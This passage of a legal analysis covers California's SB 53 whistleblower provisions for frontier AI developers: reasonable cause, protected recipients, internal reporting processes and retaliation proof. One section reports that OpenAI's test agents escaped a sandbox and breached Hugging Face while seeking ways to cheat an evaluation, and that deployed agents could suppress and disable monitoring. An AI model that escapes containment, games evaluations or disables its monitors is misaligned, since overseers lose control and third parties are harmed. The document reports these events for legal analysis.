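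OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The company had written in the safety report released with the model that the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. A spokesperson said the model had completed OpenAI's full testing and governance process and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

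OpenAI had not yet published its Frontier Governance Framework, so both sides argued about the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI would have gained little by denying that this older policy was its framework under SB 53. Unless it had published another document for the purpose, it would have been admitting that it had no framework, which is also a violation.

The reported dispute was about when the safeguards were required. The Midas Project thought a High rating for cybersecurity was enough, and OpenAI thought the model also had to be capable of long-range autonomy. OpenAI could instead have tried to argue that the safeguards were optional, since its *Preparedness Framework* describes them as "the kinds of safeguards we expect to need", which is weaker than a promise.

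The framework's structure favours the Midas reading. OpenAI had listed long-range autonomy among its "research categories", areas that did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. It would be odd for OpenAI to make a safeguard depend on a capability it was not yet formally tracking, especially without saying so clearly. OpenAI's reading makes more sense as policy. A model that loses track of its task after an hour is less likely to carry out a long deception, so safeguards against going rogue matter less for it. But compliance under SB 53 depends on what the company published, so a sensible rule that it left out doesn't help it much.

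OpenAI and the Midas Project also disagreed about whether the new model was capable of long-range autonomy. OpenAI based its judgement on proxy tests and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and said it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If the new model did have the ability, OpenAI may have broken the framework even under its own reading.

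The statement in the safety report raises the question of whether OpenAI had changed its framework. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, complained that the company had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release, and said the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. If the statement was a material change, SB 53 gave OpenAI 30 days to publish the modified framework and a justification, and a remark in one model's safety report hardly meets that requirement. If it was a clarification, the old wording still applied, and the remark is only evidence of what OpenAI had meant by it.

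When Fortune asked about the case, the Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public since.

### Would an employee have had reasonable cause?

Suppose an OpenAI engineer had read the framework as the Midas Project did and reported the release to the Attorney General. She would very probably have had reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law, even if a court later preferred OpenAI's reading.

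The company's admission that the text was ambiguous would be the employee's strongest support. If a sentence has two fair readings, it is reasonable to adopt either, and the standard requires only that her belief be reasonable. She would also have had the official High rating, the text of the safeguards and, if she worked on the release, direct knowledge that the safeguards were missing. Calvin's agreement would help a little because he is a lawyer who had read the documents, but he is not neutral, since his organisation sponsored SB 53.

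OpenAI's best answer would be that she could easily have found its explanation in the safety report. Federal courts expect whistleblowers to consider facts within easy reach, and a California court might do the same. Under that standard, she should have read the explanation but did not have to accept it. Her report would have been stronger if it had quoted OpenAI's position and given a reason to doubt it, such as that the framework itself contains no autonomy condition.

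Some versions of her case would fail. If she had known that the team had applied the safeguards without announcing them, she would have had no reason to report them missing. If she had refused to work on the release instead of reporting it, she would have needed to be right about the framework, because the law protects refusal only when there is an actual violation.

An evaluator who accepted OpenAI's reading of the framework entirely could still have had reasonable cause on separate grounds. She might have seen the proxy tests and thought that they showed long-range autonomy, or that the team had picked tests the model was bound to fail. On the facts as she saw them, the extra condition would have been met.

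### The July 2026 incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on models it was testing had left an isolated test environment and gained access to Hugging Face's systems. The models were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

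The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the California Attorney General's Office filed on 16 November, alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of their escape in the preceding weeks. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It has also told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

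#### Did OpenAI break its framework?

The version in force was presumably the one from May. OpenAI's best defence is the document's scope. Its processes for assessing and mitigating risk apply to models OpenAI has deployed externally and, "in some cases", to internal models that might get round oversight. A model still being tested has arguably not been deployed.

This limit covers risk assessment and mitigation, which have their own chapter. In the separate chapter on security, OpenAI writes that "environments are continuously monitored". After the incident, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company's monitoring had concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. An employee who compared the two statements could reasonably conclude that OpenAI had not done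 what it promised.

OpenAI could reply that the security chapter is about keeping intruders away from model weights, training data and customer data, while the August post is about watching models for bad behaviour. That is probably the more natural reading of the chapter. It fits less well with another allegation in the state's complaint, that experimental agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. The security chapter is supposed to prevent unauthorised access to the company's systems, whether the intruder is a person or a model.

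An escape doesn't prove that a company broke its framework, because a safeguard can fail even when the company has kept its promise to have one. OpenAI's framework lists notification by regulators or the press among the ways the company may learn of an incident, so finding out from Hugging Face was embarrassing but not a clear violation. In an August letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), fifteen other states wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated. If so, OpenAI was careless, but it broke the framework only if the framework promised such a check. The states also asked OpenAI to protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct from retaliation, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office).

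California's lawsuit against OpenAI doesn't settle the question either. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles a claim under SB 53, but its caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The internal policies may also include rules that OpenAI never published, which SB 53 doesn't make binding. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

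On the public evidence, a breach of the framework is only arguable. An employee who knew before July that certain test environments had no monitoring would have been in a much better position to judge than any outsider, and probably had reasonable cause to report it.

#### Was it a critical safety incident?

The state concluded that the attack did not meet the threshold for reporting to OES. That conclusion was right for most of the four kinds of incident.

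Nobody has reported any deaths or injuries, so the loss of control didn't count under either chapter. The incident also caused nothing close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which rules out harm from a catastrophic risk. Unauthorised access to model weights is slightly more complicated, because Hugging Face hosts a great many models. If the agents reached any weights there and the intrusion led to loss of or damage to property, the event could have met the Whistleblower chapter's definition, though not the Transparency chapter's narrower one.

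That leaves deception, which can count under both chapters even if nobody is hurt. The test the agents were taking apparently measured their abilities, not their honesty, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably didn't apply. The other condition is materially increased catastrophic risk, and a model attacking a real company without instructions seems a fair sign of that. The weak point is whether the agents deceived OpenAI or simply escaped while nobody was looking, which only someone who had read their logs could determine.

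A later disclosure may fit better. Boone reports that in October OpenAI said it had found that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents actually did this by deceiving their overseers, outside a test meant to provoke it, both definitions might cover the event. It would also be an example of models getting around oversight, the only internal risk that OpenAI's framework expressly mentions. If the company found such a case and did not report it to OES within 15 days, an employee who knew this would have good grounds to report a violation.

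### The incentive to be vague

The main objection to enforcing frameworks that companies write themselves is that enforcement rewards weak policies, an objection Bullock and Arnold raised about whistleblower protection. A company can replace "will" with "may", or publish a revised framework when a promise becomes inconvenient. A good deal of evidence supports the objection.

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as important as pausing development. They concluded that vague wording made it hard to tell whether companies had kept their commitments, and they thought it legally unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53. Some commitments had also weakened over time without a clear justification. Companies' scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%, and no company reached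 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

The scores look worse than they are, partly because the researchers borrowed their criteria from fields such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their methods. An employee may also still be able to check a company's promises even if the company scored low for omitting internal audits. The researchers acknowledged that scoring involves subjective judgement. Their finding on discretionary language is the one that matters for whistleblowers, and OpenAI's legal framework, published later, still contains plenty of such language.

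Companies can also weaken a promise without rewriting it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk didn't rise. A company with such a clause in its binding framework can relax a safeguard and still comply with the framework. Stelling and colleagues found several companies that measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could lower standards across the industry.

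A company may avoid breaking its framework even more easily by keeping its specific rules out of that legal document. In August 2026, OpenAI announced new research rules that included monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluation runs in which its more capable models use tools, and having staff pause suspicious activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of the most serious alerts. These rules are much firmer than "appropriate safety mitigations", but they appeared in a blog post. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the company as still working on a framework to codify its training practices. Until a company puts such rules into its binding framework, an employee who sees colleagues ignore them can't report that the framework was broken. She would have to argue that the company had made a misleading statement about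 how it manages catastrophic risk.

#### What limits the incentive

Anthropic, which supports the law, argued that it would ensure that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later", in a post quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (2025). A company may still abandon a commitment, but it must publish any material change and the reason for it. This requirement partly fixes the lack of explanations that Stelling and colleagues complained about.

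Employees can also check the justification. If a company drops its pathogen review and says the review never found anything useful, an engineer who knows it caught two serious failures last year can report that claim as a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. A vague justification would be harder to challenge.

The 30-day period still lets a company act before it explains why, and in the meantime employees may be the only people who know anything has changed.

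Annual review is a weaker safeguard because developers must update a framework only "as appropriate," the same phrase that makes so many frameworks hard to enforce.

The list of required subjects has more effect, because a company can be vague about a subject but can't leave it out. The requirement may already have made some difference. Only four of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored mentioned anything like an executive risk officer. OpenAI was not one of them, but its legal framework now has a chapter on who is responsible for managing risk.

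Companies that operate in both California and the European Union also have less to gain from writing an empty document for California, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires them to give regulators safety frameworks that meet specified criteria. OpenAI uses the same document for California and as the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU code.

Vague wording can also backfire on a company, which the objection overlooks. Wording such as "We may run further tests" gives the company discretion, so an employee who reports that nobody ran them has no case. Ambiguous wording makes more employee reports reasonable, though it may save the company from a penalty, since a judge might accept its reading. OpenAI's safeguards for High models were ambiguous, because the company admitted that readers could disagree about when they applied. A company that wants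 to avoid such reports has to be precise about its promises or open about not making any.

Openly noncommittal frameworks are the harder problem. More publicity won't solve it, but requiring companies to meet the best standards already in the industry might. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the strongest commitment made by any of its peers on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

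## Where a report can be sent, and what the company must provide

An employee can lose protection by reporting to the wrong person, even with solid evidence that the company broke its framework. SB 53's whistleblower chapter protects reports to four kinds of recipient: the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. The employee can go to any of them first. Section 1102.5 has a longer list that includes any government agency, but it covers only reports of lawbreaking, so a report of danger alone has fewer protected recipients.

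| Recipient | Danger report by a covered employee | Violation report by any employee |
|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Protected | Protected |
| Federal agency | Protected | Protected |
| Committee of Congress holding a hearing | Probably protected | Protected |
| Single member of Congress | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Committee of the California Legislature holding a hearing | Not protected | Protected |
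| OES or the local police | Not protected | Protected |
| Manager | Protected | Protected |
| Colleague able to investigate or correct the problem | Protected if the colleague is also a covered employee | Protected |
| Journalist or the public | Not expressly protected | Not expressly protected |

### The Attorney General

Luskin wondered whether SB 53 means the California Attorney General or the US one. It almost certainly means California's, because the same section lets covered employees use the state Attorney General's hotline. Reports to the US Attorney General are also protected, because that office is a federal authority.

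California's Attorney General is the surest recipient outside the company, because the office can receive both kinds of report and nobody else can sue a developer for penalties under the Transparency chapter.

The hotline suits reports of violations better than reports of danger. Under *Labor Code section 1102.7*, it takes calls from people with information about possible violations of statutes, regulations or a company's duties to its shareholders, investors or employees. The Attorney General must refer each call to the "appropriate government authority". A notice to workers from the California Department of Industrial Relations describes the same procedure and gives the number, 1-800-952-5225. SB 53 lets covered employees use the line for danger reports too, but the Legislature didn't change the referral rule to match. If a caller describes a dangerous model but no violation of law, it's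 unclear which authority should get the call. A caller with a danger report should therefore say that the report is under Section 1107.1, and follow up in writing.

The hotline statute requires the Attorney General, or the agency that receives the referral, to keep the caller's identity and her employer's name confidential "during the initial review". The Institute for Law & AI's claim that the outside channels have no confidentiality requirement is therefore too strong.

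The law is much less clear about what happens to a report after the initial review. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, but it doesn't mention reports from other staff, which would be exempt only if some general exemption applied. The Attorney General may pass a covered employee's report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. That list doesn't include the reporter's identity, although the Attorney General must protect it in the office's annual public report. An employee who is worried about being identified can have a lawyer ask how the office will handle her name before she gives it.

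### Federal authorities and Congress

SB 53 doesn't define "federal authority" or name any agency. It also doesn't require the authority to have power over AI, so a report to the FBI should count even if the FBI can do nothing about a danger that breaks no law.

Luskin and the Institute both question whether Congress counts as an "authority" under SB 53. Luskin points out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act names members and committees of Congress as recipients, so a company could argue that California's lawmakers would have named them too if they had wanted them covered. An employee could reasonably reply that "authority" is a broader word than "agency" and that courts must read SB 53 liberally. That argument is stronger for a committee that can hold hearings and issue subpoenas than for a single member, who can do little alone.

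Section 1102.5 protects a covered employee who testifies about a violation of law to a legislative committee holding an inquiry. SB 53 has no equivalent for reports of danger. If a California legislative committee invited her to testify about a danger that broke no law, as William Saunders once testified before a US Senate committee, she would have no clear protection, because the state Legislature is neither the Attorney General nor a federal authority. She would be wise to send the same information to the Attorney General before testifying.

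Authorities abroad are not on SB 53's list either. The European Union's AI Office has an online tool for whistleblowers. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the part of the EU's code of practice that forbids retaliation against people who report systemic risks to the competent authorities. A researcher in San Francisco could point to that commitment, but she might not be able to enforce it.

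### Managers and colleagues

A manager who receives a report can stop a release the same afternoon, which an outside recipient is unlikely to do. SB 53 protects reports made only within the company, but some whistleblower laws don't. The US Supreme Court has held that the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal law on financial wrongdoing, doesn't protect people from retaliation if they report only internally.

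Reporting internally still carries the greater risk of retaliation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, cites two Securities and Exchange Commission figures in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). About 75% of successful whistleblowers had reported internally first, compared with 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. Taken at face value, these figures make retaliation about six times as likely for people who report internally first. The ratio is only a rough guide because the two figures describe different groups. A higher risk makes sense, though, because a company can't retaliate against a whistleblower it doesn't know about.

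The fourth recipient is a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. Section 1102.5 lets an employee report to any colleague with that authority, but for a danger report the colleague must also be a covered employee. The head of biological risk testing surely qualifies, and a human resources officer probably doesn't. A compliance officer is a less clear case. The employee can argue that a compliance officer who handles reports of catastrophic danger is "addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. That seems right, but she can avoid the question by also sending the report to her manager or the head of safety. Telling a friend on another team doesn't count, because the friend has no authority to investigate or correct the problem.

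### OES

An employee who warns OES about a danger that breaks no law has no protection from either law. OES isn't among the recipients in Section 1107.1(a). Its reporting portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers, but it has no category for an employee's warning about a danger.

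An employee who reports a real incident to OES too early may not be protected. Suppose a company discovers an incident on the Monday it occurs, and a covered employee tells OES on Thursday. Unless the 24-hour rule for imminent danger applies, the company still has 12 days to report, so there may be no violation for her to disclose, and Section 1102.5 protects only disclosures of violations. If the incident shows a continuing danger, the Attorney General is the safer recipient. Otherwise, she is safer waiting until the company misses its deadline.

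Developers must send their incident reports to OES. CEB's guide for lawyers, *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California’s TFAIA*, mistakenly tells them to report to the Attorney General. For an employee's report, however, the Attorney General is a better recipient than OES.

### The press and the public

SB 53 doesn't expressly protect covered employees who go to the press or the public, because neither is on its list of recipients. Luskin nevertheless describes it as protecting those who "warn the public". Teresa Chambers, the Park Police chief, won her case after speaking to a Washington Post reporter, but the federal act that protected her doesn't limit ordinary disclosures to named recipients. An AI engineer who gave the same kind of interview would fall outside the Whistleblower chapter, even if her warning were accurate.

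European law gives more protection to whistleblowers who go public. The EU's whistleblowing directive protects people who do so after other channels fail. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* pointed to this protection and criticised California's expert group for not discussing public disclosure even when harm is imminent. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) tells staff in the EU that the law may protect them for going to the media if, for example, they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. The policy also lists media leaks as misconduct, and it offers staff in California no such exception.

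The case for leaving the press out is strongest for technical material. A test report showing how a model helps with a pathogen could help someone make one, and leaked model weights would be more dangerous. But the Legislature could have protected an employee who tells a reporter that a review never took place without protecting one who hands over test results.

Disclosing confidential material can be legally risky even when the recipient is on the list. SB 53 stops a developer from using a contract to block a protected report, but it protects "disclosing" information and doesn't mention copying files. OpenAI's policy treats taking documents out of its systems as theft "unless protected by law", and an earlier explanation of the policy distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence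 to a government official or a lawyer, but only for reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. It may not cover a report about a danger that involves no suspected violation.

A careful employee would describe the facts, give the title and location of each document, and let the Attorney General demand the originals. Kodama and Chen advise staff to see a lawyer before reporting, inside or outside the company, and note that many whistleblower lawyers offer a free first consultation.

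### Contracts that block reports

Section 1107.1(a) forbids every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a rule, policy or contract that prevents covered employees from making protected reports. Because the ban covers enforcement, it also applies to older agreements. If a researcher signed a sweeping non-disclosure agreement in 2023, the company can't use it now to stop her making a protected report to the Attorney General.

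A second ban covers contracts that prevent a covered employee from making any disclosure that Section 1102.5 protects, such as a report of securities fraud. This ban uses only the words "enter into", so it doesn't clearly reach contracts signed before 2026. Section 1102.5 separately bans rules and policies that block such reports, which narrows the gap.

Neither ban stops a company from forbidding its staff to criticise it in public. AIWI reports that after the 2024 controversy OpenAI dropped non-disparagement clauses from new contracts and released former staff from old ones, except where the promise was mutual. Anthropic removed them from its standard agreements and said it wouldn't enforce existing ones against employees who raise safety concerns. Other companies could decide differently. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Meta obtained an emergency arbitration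 ruling against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces $50,000 for each breach of her non-disparagement agreement. SB 53 wouldn't have helped her, because she was addressing the public and her job didn't involve critical safety incidents.

Exit agreements, the source of the original grievance, are a harder case. A company might argue that an agreement taking effect after a researcher leaves doesn't restrict a "covered employee", because she is no longer an employee by then. She could answer that she was one when she signed, which is when the company "entered into" the contract. Her reading is better, because the ban would otherwise miss the kind of agreement that Saunders described to the Senate.

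### The notice of rights

Frontier developers of every size must also give covered employees a clear notice of their rights and responsibilities. A company can do this by keeping a notice posted in every workplace, giving new staff an equivalent notice and periodically sending one to remote workers. Alternatively, it can send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure they all acknowledge it.

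To collect acknowledgements from every covered employee, a company has to decide who is covered. It can avoid that decision by putting up a poster instead, which can leave staff unsure whether they are covered.

The notice does at least address a real problem. AIWI surveyed insiders at frontier AI companies before SB 53 passed. One said they weren't well informed about their company's procedures and found it uncomfortable to ask. Another would not have approached a regulator without knowing whom to contact. AIWI called the results preliminary and gave no sample size, so they don't show how common these problems were.

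### The anonymous internal process

Large frontier developers must also provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Transparency chapter. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

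The company must send monthly updates even to a person who reports anonymously, so it needs a system that carries messages both ways, which a suggestion box doesn't. Beyond that, the Legislature didn't define "reasonable," and the process can fail in several ways.

Anonymity does little to protect a reporter when few people could have written the report, such as when only five people saw the test result it describes. The Institute for Law & AI warns that companies can probably identify reporters, especially if they restrict the channel to covered employees, and that nothing expressly forbids them from trying. Opening the channel to all staff helps a little, but a report's contents usually reveal more about who wrote it than the list of people allowed to use the channel.

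The people running the channel may also deter staff from reporting. The Institute is concerned about in-house legal teams, whose duty is to the company. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders in general to avoid internal channels for the same reason. Involving lawyers also raises the problem of privilege, the rule that keeps legal advice confidential. CEB's guide recommends that lawyers advise developers on privilege when they preserve investigative material. That is ordinary advice, but privilege could prevent an employee who later sues from seeing what the investigation found.

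If a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the company's duty to share reports with its officers and directors "shall not apply with respect to that officer or director". Read literally, this lets the company withhold the report from the accused person but doesn't require it to. An employee could fairly argue that a process which shows complaints to the accused isn't "reasonable", but she might have to litigate the point.

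#### Good faith and reasonable cause

An employee may use the internal process if she believes "in good faith" that her information shows a danger or a violation. To be protected from retaliation, she must meet a higher standard and have reasonable cause for that belief.

Suppose a tester honestly reports an alarming score through the anonymous process, having missed a colleague's note that a software bug caused it. The process allows her report, but if the company works out who she is and fires her for it, the company can argue that she had no reasonable cause, so the Whistleblower chapter doesn't protect her. The Institute identified this gap in January 2026. The Legislature could close it with one sentence forbidding retaliation for any report that the process allows.

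The lower standard still helps an employee get a concern looked at. But she may end up defending an anonymous report under her own name, so it needs as much care to prepare as a signed one.

### What the companies' policies provide

OpenAI has published the fullest policy, a 13-page document dated 12 January 2026. On paper, it promises staff more than SB 53 does. It applies to contractors as well as employees, and it says staff can go to outside authorities, including Congress, without notifying the company. It also mentions the Attorney General's hotline for reports of SB 53 violations or "potentially catastrophic safety issues". Staff can raise a safety concern about any risk of harm, with no 50-casualty threshold.

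OpenAI defines good faith a little unusually, requiring "a reasonable belief" that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. That is stricter than ordinary honesty, although the belief can be quite modest. The tester who missed the bug might qualify, since it could be reasonable to think her score deserved a second look.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged that OpenAI had significantly or partially addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. For instance, the Compliance team is now responsible for the anonymous line, after AIWI objected to the Legal team's role. AIWI also found that the policy doesn't explicitly commit to monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors, a yearly notice or a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. These omissions don't prove a violation. SB 53 requires a company to send the updates,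 but doesn't require its policy to promise them. The law makes the yearly notice optional for a company that uses posters, and it doesn't require a separate route for complaints about leaders.

The missing monthly updates matter most for reports of danger. OpenAI promises an update within 30 days when someone reports misconduct, which includes breaking the law. For a safety concern, it promises only to tell the person when the review is finished. It says the review isn't a formal investigation and is meant to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law could wait months without an update and then learn that those people had decided to continue.

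AIWI was too hopeful in reading the policy's open access as a sign that OpenAI treats all its staff as covered employees. OpenAI uses the same reporting line for bribery and harassment, so the line would be open to everybody in any case.

Anthropic's published policy is narrower. In December 2025, AIWI described it as covering breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, with unpublished policies covering other misconduct. The Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, so an employee who thinks the company has broken its legally binding Frontier Compliance Framework should check which channel applies. Anonymous reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if they concern that officer. This has one legal advantage over OpenAI's arrangement: the officer's job is to manage catastrophic risk, so he is clearly a covered employee. However, he may review complaints about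 work he oversees.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, scored companies' policies on 29 items using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | What is public | Who receives anonymous reports | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Responsible Scaling Officer | 5.7 |
| Google | A code of conduct with reporting channels and a ban on retaliation | Not published | 5.6 |
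| OpenAI | The full policy | Compliance team | 5.4 |
| Meta | A code of conduct and a general reporting line; its whistleblower policy is internal | For AI risks, a process still in development | 4.7 |
| xAI | No policy | Not published | 1.0 |

The scores are useful for finding gaps but not for ranking the top three companies. The Future of Life Institute gave zero wherever it had no information, so a company with good unpublished practices scores badly. Some marks also look wrong. OpenAI got zero for anonymous two-way communication, yet its policy describes such a channel. Full marks on that item would raise its score to about 5.6, level with Google and Anthropic.

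Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was still developing its process for reports about AI risk, several months after SB 53 took effect. If Meta is a large frontier developer, its general reporting line must meet the law's requirements in the meantime. xAI, which is almost certainly a large frontier developer, has said that its staff can take concerns about "imminent threats to public safety" to government agencies. SB 53 doesn't require a threat to be imminent, so if xAI's notice to staff describes their rights in the same way, it understates them.

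### From an internal report to the Attorney General

Suppose the engineer tests models for biological risk at a large frontier developer in California. The company's framework promises a pathogen review before every release. On Monday 1 February 2027, the company releases a model without that review. She saves a dated copy of the framework that day.

On Wednesday 3 February she uses the anonymous process. She quotes the promise and says that the review didn't happen and that the model gave accurate pathogen instructions in a third of her own tests. She leaves out a conversation that only she and her manager had, because it would identify her, and she keeps the receipt. Staying anonymous may make it harder to prove later that the company knew who made the report.

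The first monthly update is due by 3 March, which is also the deadline for publishing any change the company made to its framework on the day of the release. The company publishes no change. In the update, it tells her that the matter is with the appropriate decision makers, which may satisfy the duty to report on status. SB 53 doesn't oblige the company to agree with her or to do anything about the review.

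She sees a lawyer on 5 March and sends a written report to the Attorney General on Monday 8 March. It describes the skipped review as a violation and her test results as evidence of a danger, so that if one ground fails, the other may still protect her. She lists the relevant documents by title and location and leaves out the pathogen instructions. If the company counts by calendar quarters, its officers and directors, except any she has accused of wrongdoing, should see her internal report by 31 March.

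Reporting to the company first gave it a chance to fix the problem and created a record that it knew about the problem. It also took five weeks, during which anyone could use the model. She could lawfully have gone to the Attorney General on 1 February, and she probably should have, given how bad the test results were.

On 11 March a journalist who has heard about the missing review calls her. If she confirms the story, the company can say it fired her for the leak and not for her report.

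## Proving retaliation and getting a remedy

Suppose the engineer refuses to comment. On 29 March 2027, three weeks after she wrote to the Attorney General, her manager fires her for poor performance. She had received an excellent review in early 2026, but she missed two deadlines that autumn, and in December her manager gave her until June to improve.

To win under SB 53, a fired whistleblower has to connect the firing to her report. The act makes that easier than many employment laws do, and it lets a judge act quickly to protect her job. It is much less clear about what money she can recover.

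### Two stages of proof

Section 1107.1(g) splits the burden of proof. The employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that retaliation was "a contributing factor" in what the company did to her, though it needn't be the main one. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, meaning that its claim is highly probable, that it would have done the same thing "for legitimate, independent reasons" even if she had never made a report. A company that proves only that it would probably have fired her anyway loses.

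The California Legislature took this test almost word for word from Section 1102.6, which has applied to claims under Section 1102.5 since 2003. Some courts instead used the *McDonnell Douglas* test from discrimination law, which the law firm Severson & Werson describes as a search for the single true reason behind an employer's action. An employee with a real blemish on her record could easily lose under that test, because she had to show that the employer's stated reason was a pretext.

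Wallen Lawson worked for the paint maker PPG and reported that his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so that PPG wouldn't have to buy it back from the store. PPG later fired him, citing poor performance. A federal judge ruled for PPG because Lawson hadn't shown that this explanation was a pretext. In January 2022, the California Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* that Section 1102.6 sets the test for his claim, but it did not decide whether PPG had retaliated.

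*Lawson* does not bind a court on the meaning of SB 53, but the bill's wording is so close to Section 1102.6 that a judge would have little reason to go back to the older test. One difference is that Section 1102.6, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, applies in a "civil action or administrative proceeding", while Section 1107.1(g) mentions only a civil action. An employee can also complain to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who investigates retaliation. If her complaint rests only on a danger report, the company could argue that the favourable test doesn't apply. The omission looks accidental, because the next subdivision of SB 53 refers to administrative proceedings.

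### The engineer's case

The engineer must first show that the company knew she had made a report, which is difficult because her internal report was anonymous. Her lawyer would ask for messages speculating about who wrote it, and for any record of the company checking who had opened the pathogen results.

Suppose those messages show that on 10 March a director told her manager he was fairly sure who had gone to the Attorney General, and that nobody had mentioned firing her before then. Together with the timing, that is probably enough for the first stage, even if her manager was genuinely unhappy with her work.

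To win the second stage, the company has to show that it would have fired her in March for missing the deadlines even if she had made no reports. Proving that she missed them isn't enough. The December note weakens its case because it gave her until June. Evidence that a colleague who missed three deadlines kept his job would weaken it too. An email approving her dismissal, sent on 20 January, two weeks before her first report, would help the company a great deal, especially if the company had also dismissed other testers with similar records.

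If the jury thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have fired her anyway, she wins, because 60% isn't highly probable. Under *McDonnell Douglas* she might well have lost on the same evidence, because the missed deadlines were real.

If she had confirmed the journalist's story, the company could have cited the leak as its independent reason for firing her. It would still have had to prove that it would have fired her for the leak even if she had never gone to the Attorney General.

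The timing may also help her. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination* describes a rebuttable presumption of retaliation when an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of protected activity. The presumption dates from January 2024, according to the employment lawyer Smith (2026). It is in Section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which covers conduct protected by Chapter 5 of the relevant part of the code. Chapter 5 includes Section 1102.5, but SB 53 created a separate Chapter 5.1. The engineer can therefore use the presumption for her report of the skipped review, because skipping it was a violation, but perhaps not for her warning about the model's danger.

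### Temporary injunctions

A retaliation case can take years, and an employee without a salary may have to settle early. Section 1107.1(h) lets her ask a superior court for a temporary order while the case continues. She can file in any county where the violation allegedly occurred or the company does business.

California judges normally weigh the applicant's chance of winning and the harm to each side when deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction. Under SB 53, a judge must grant "appropriate" relief once the employee shows reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. Because the provision says that relief "shall be issued", the more natural reading is that the judge can choose the kind of order but must make one, although a company could argue that "appropriate" allows a judge to grant nothing.

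The judge must also consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. If five people saw the engineer's test results, the other four will have noticed what happened to her. A statement from one of them that he had dropped a planned report would be useful evidence. So would a sudden fall in reports made through the company's anonymous process.

SB 53 doesn't list the orders a judge may make. The obvious one is to give a fired employee her job back. If the company doesn't want her near its models, the judge could perhaps order it to keep paying her and let her shares continue to vest. A court could also step in before any dismissal, for example by stopping a company from enforcing an old non-disclosure agreement against a covered employee. An employee can't use SB 53's injunction provision to stop the release of a dangerous model, because the injunction is a remedy for retaliation or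 for silencing employees.

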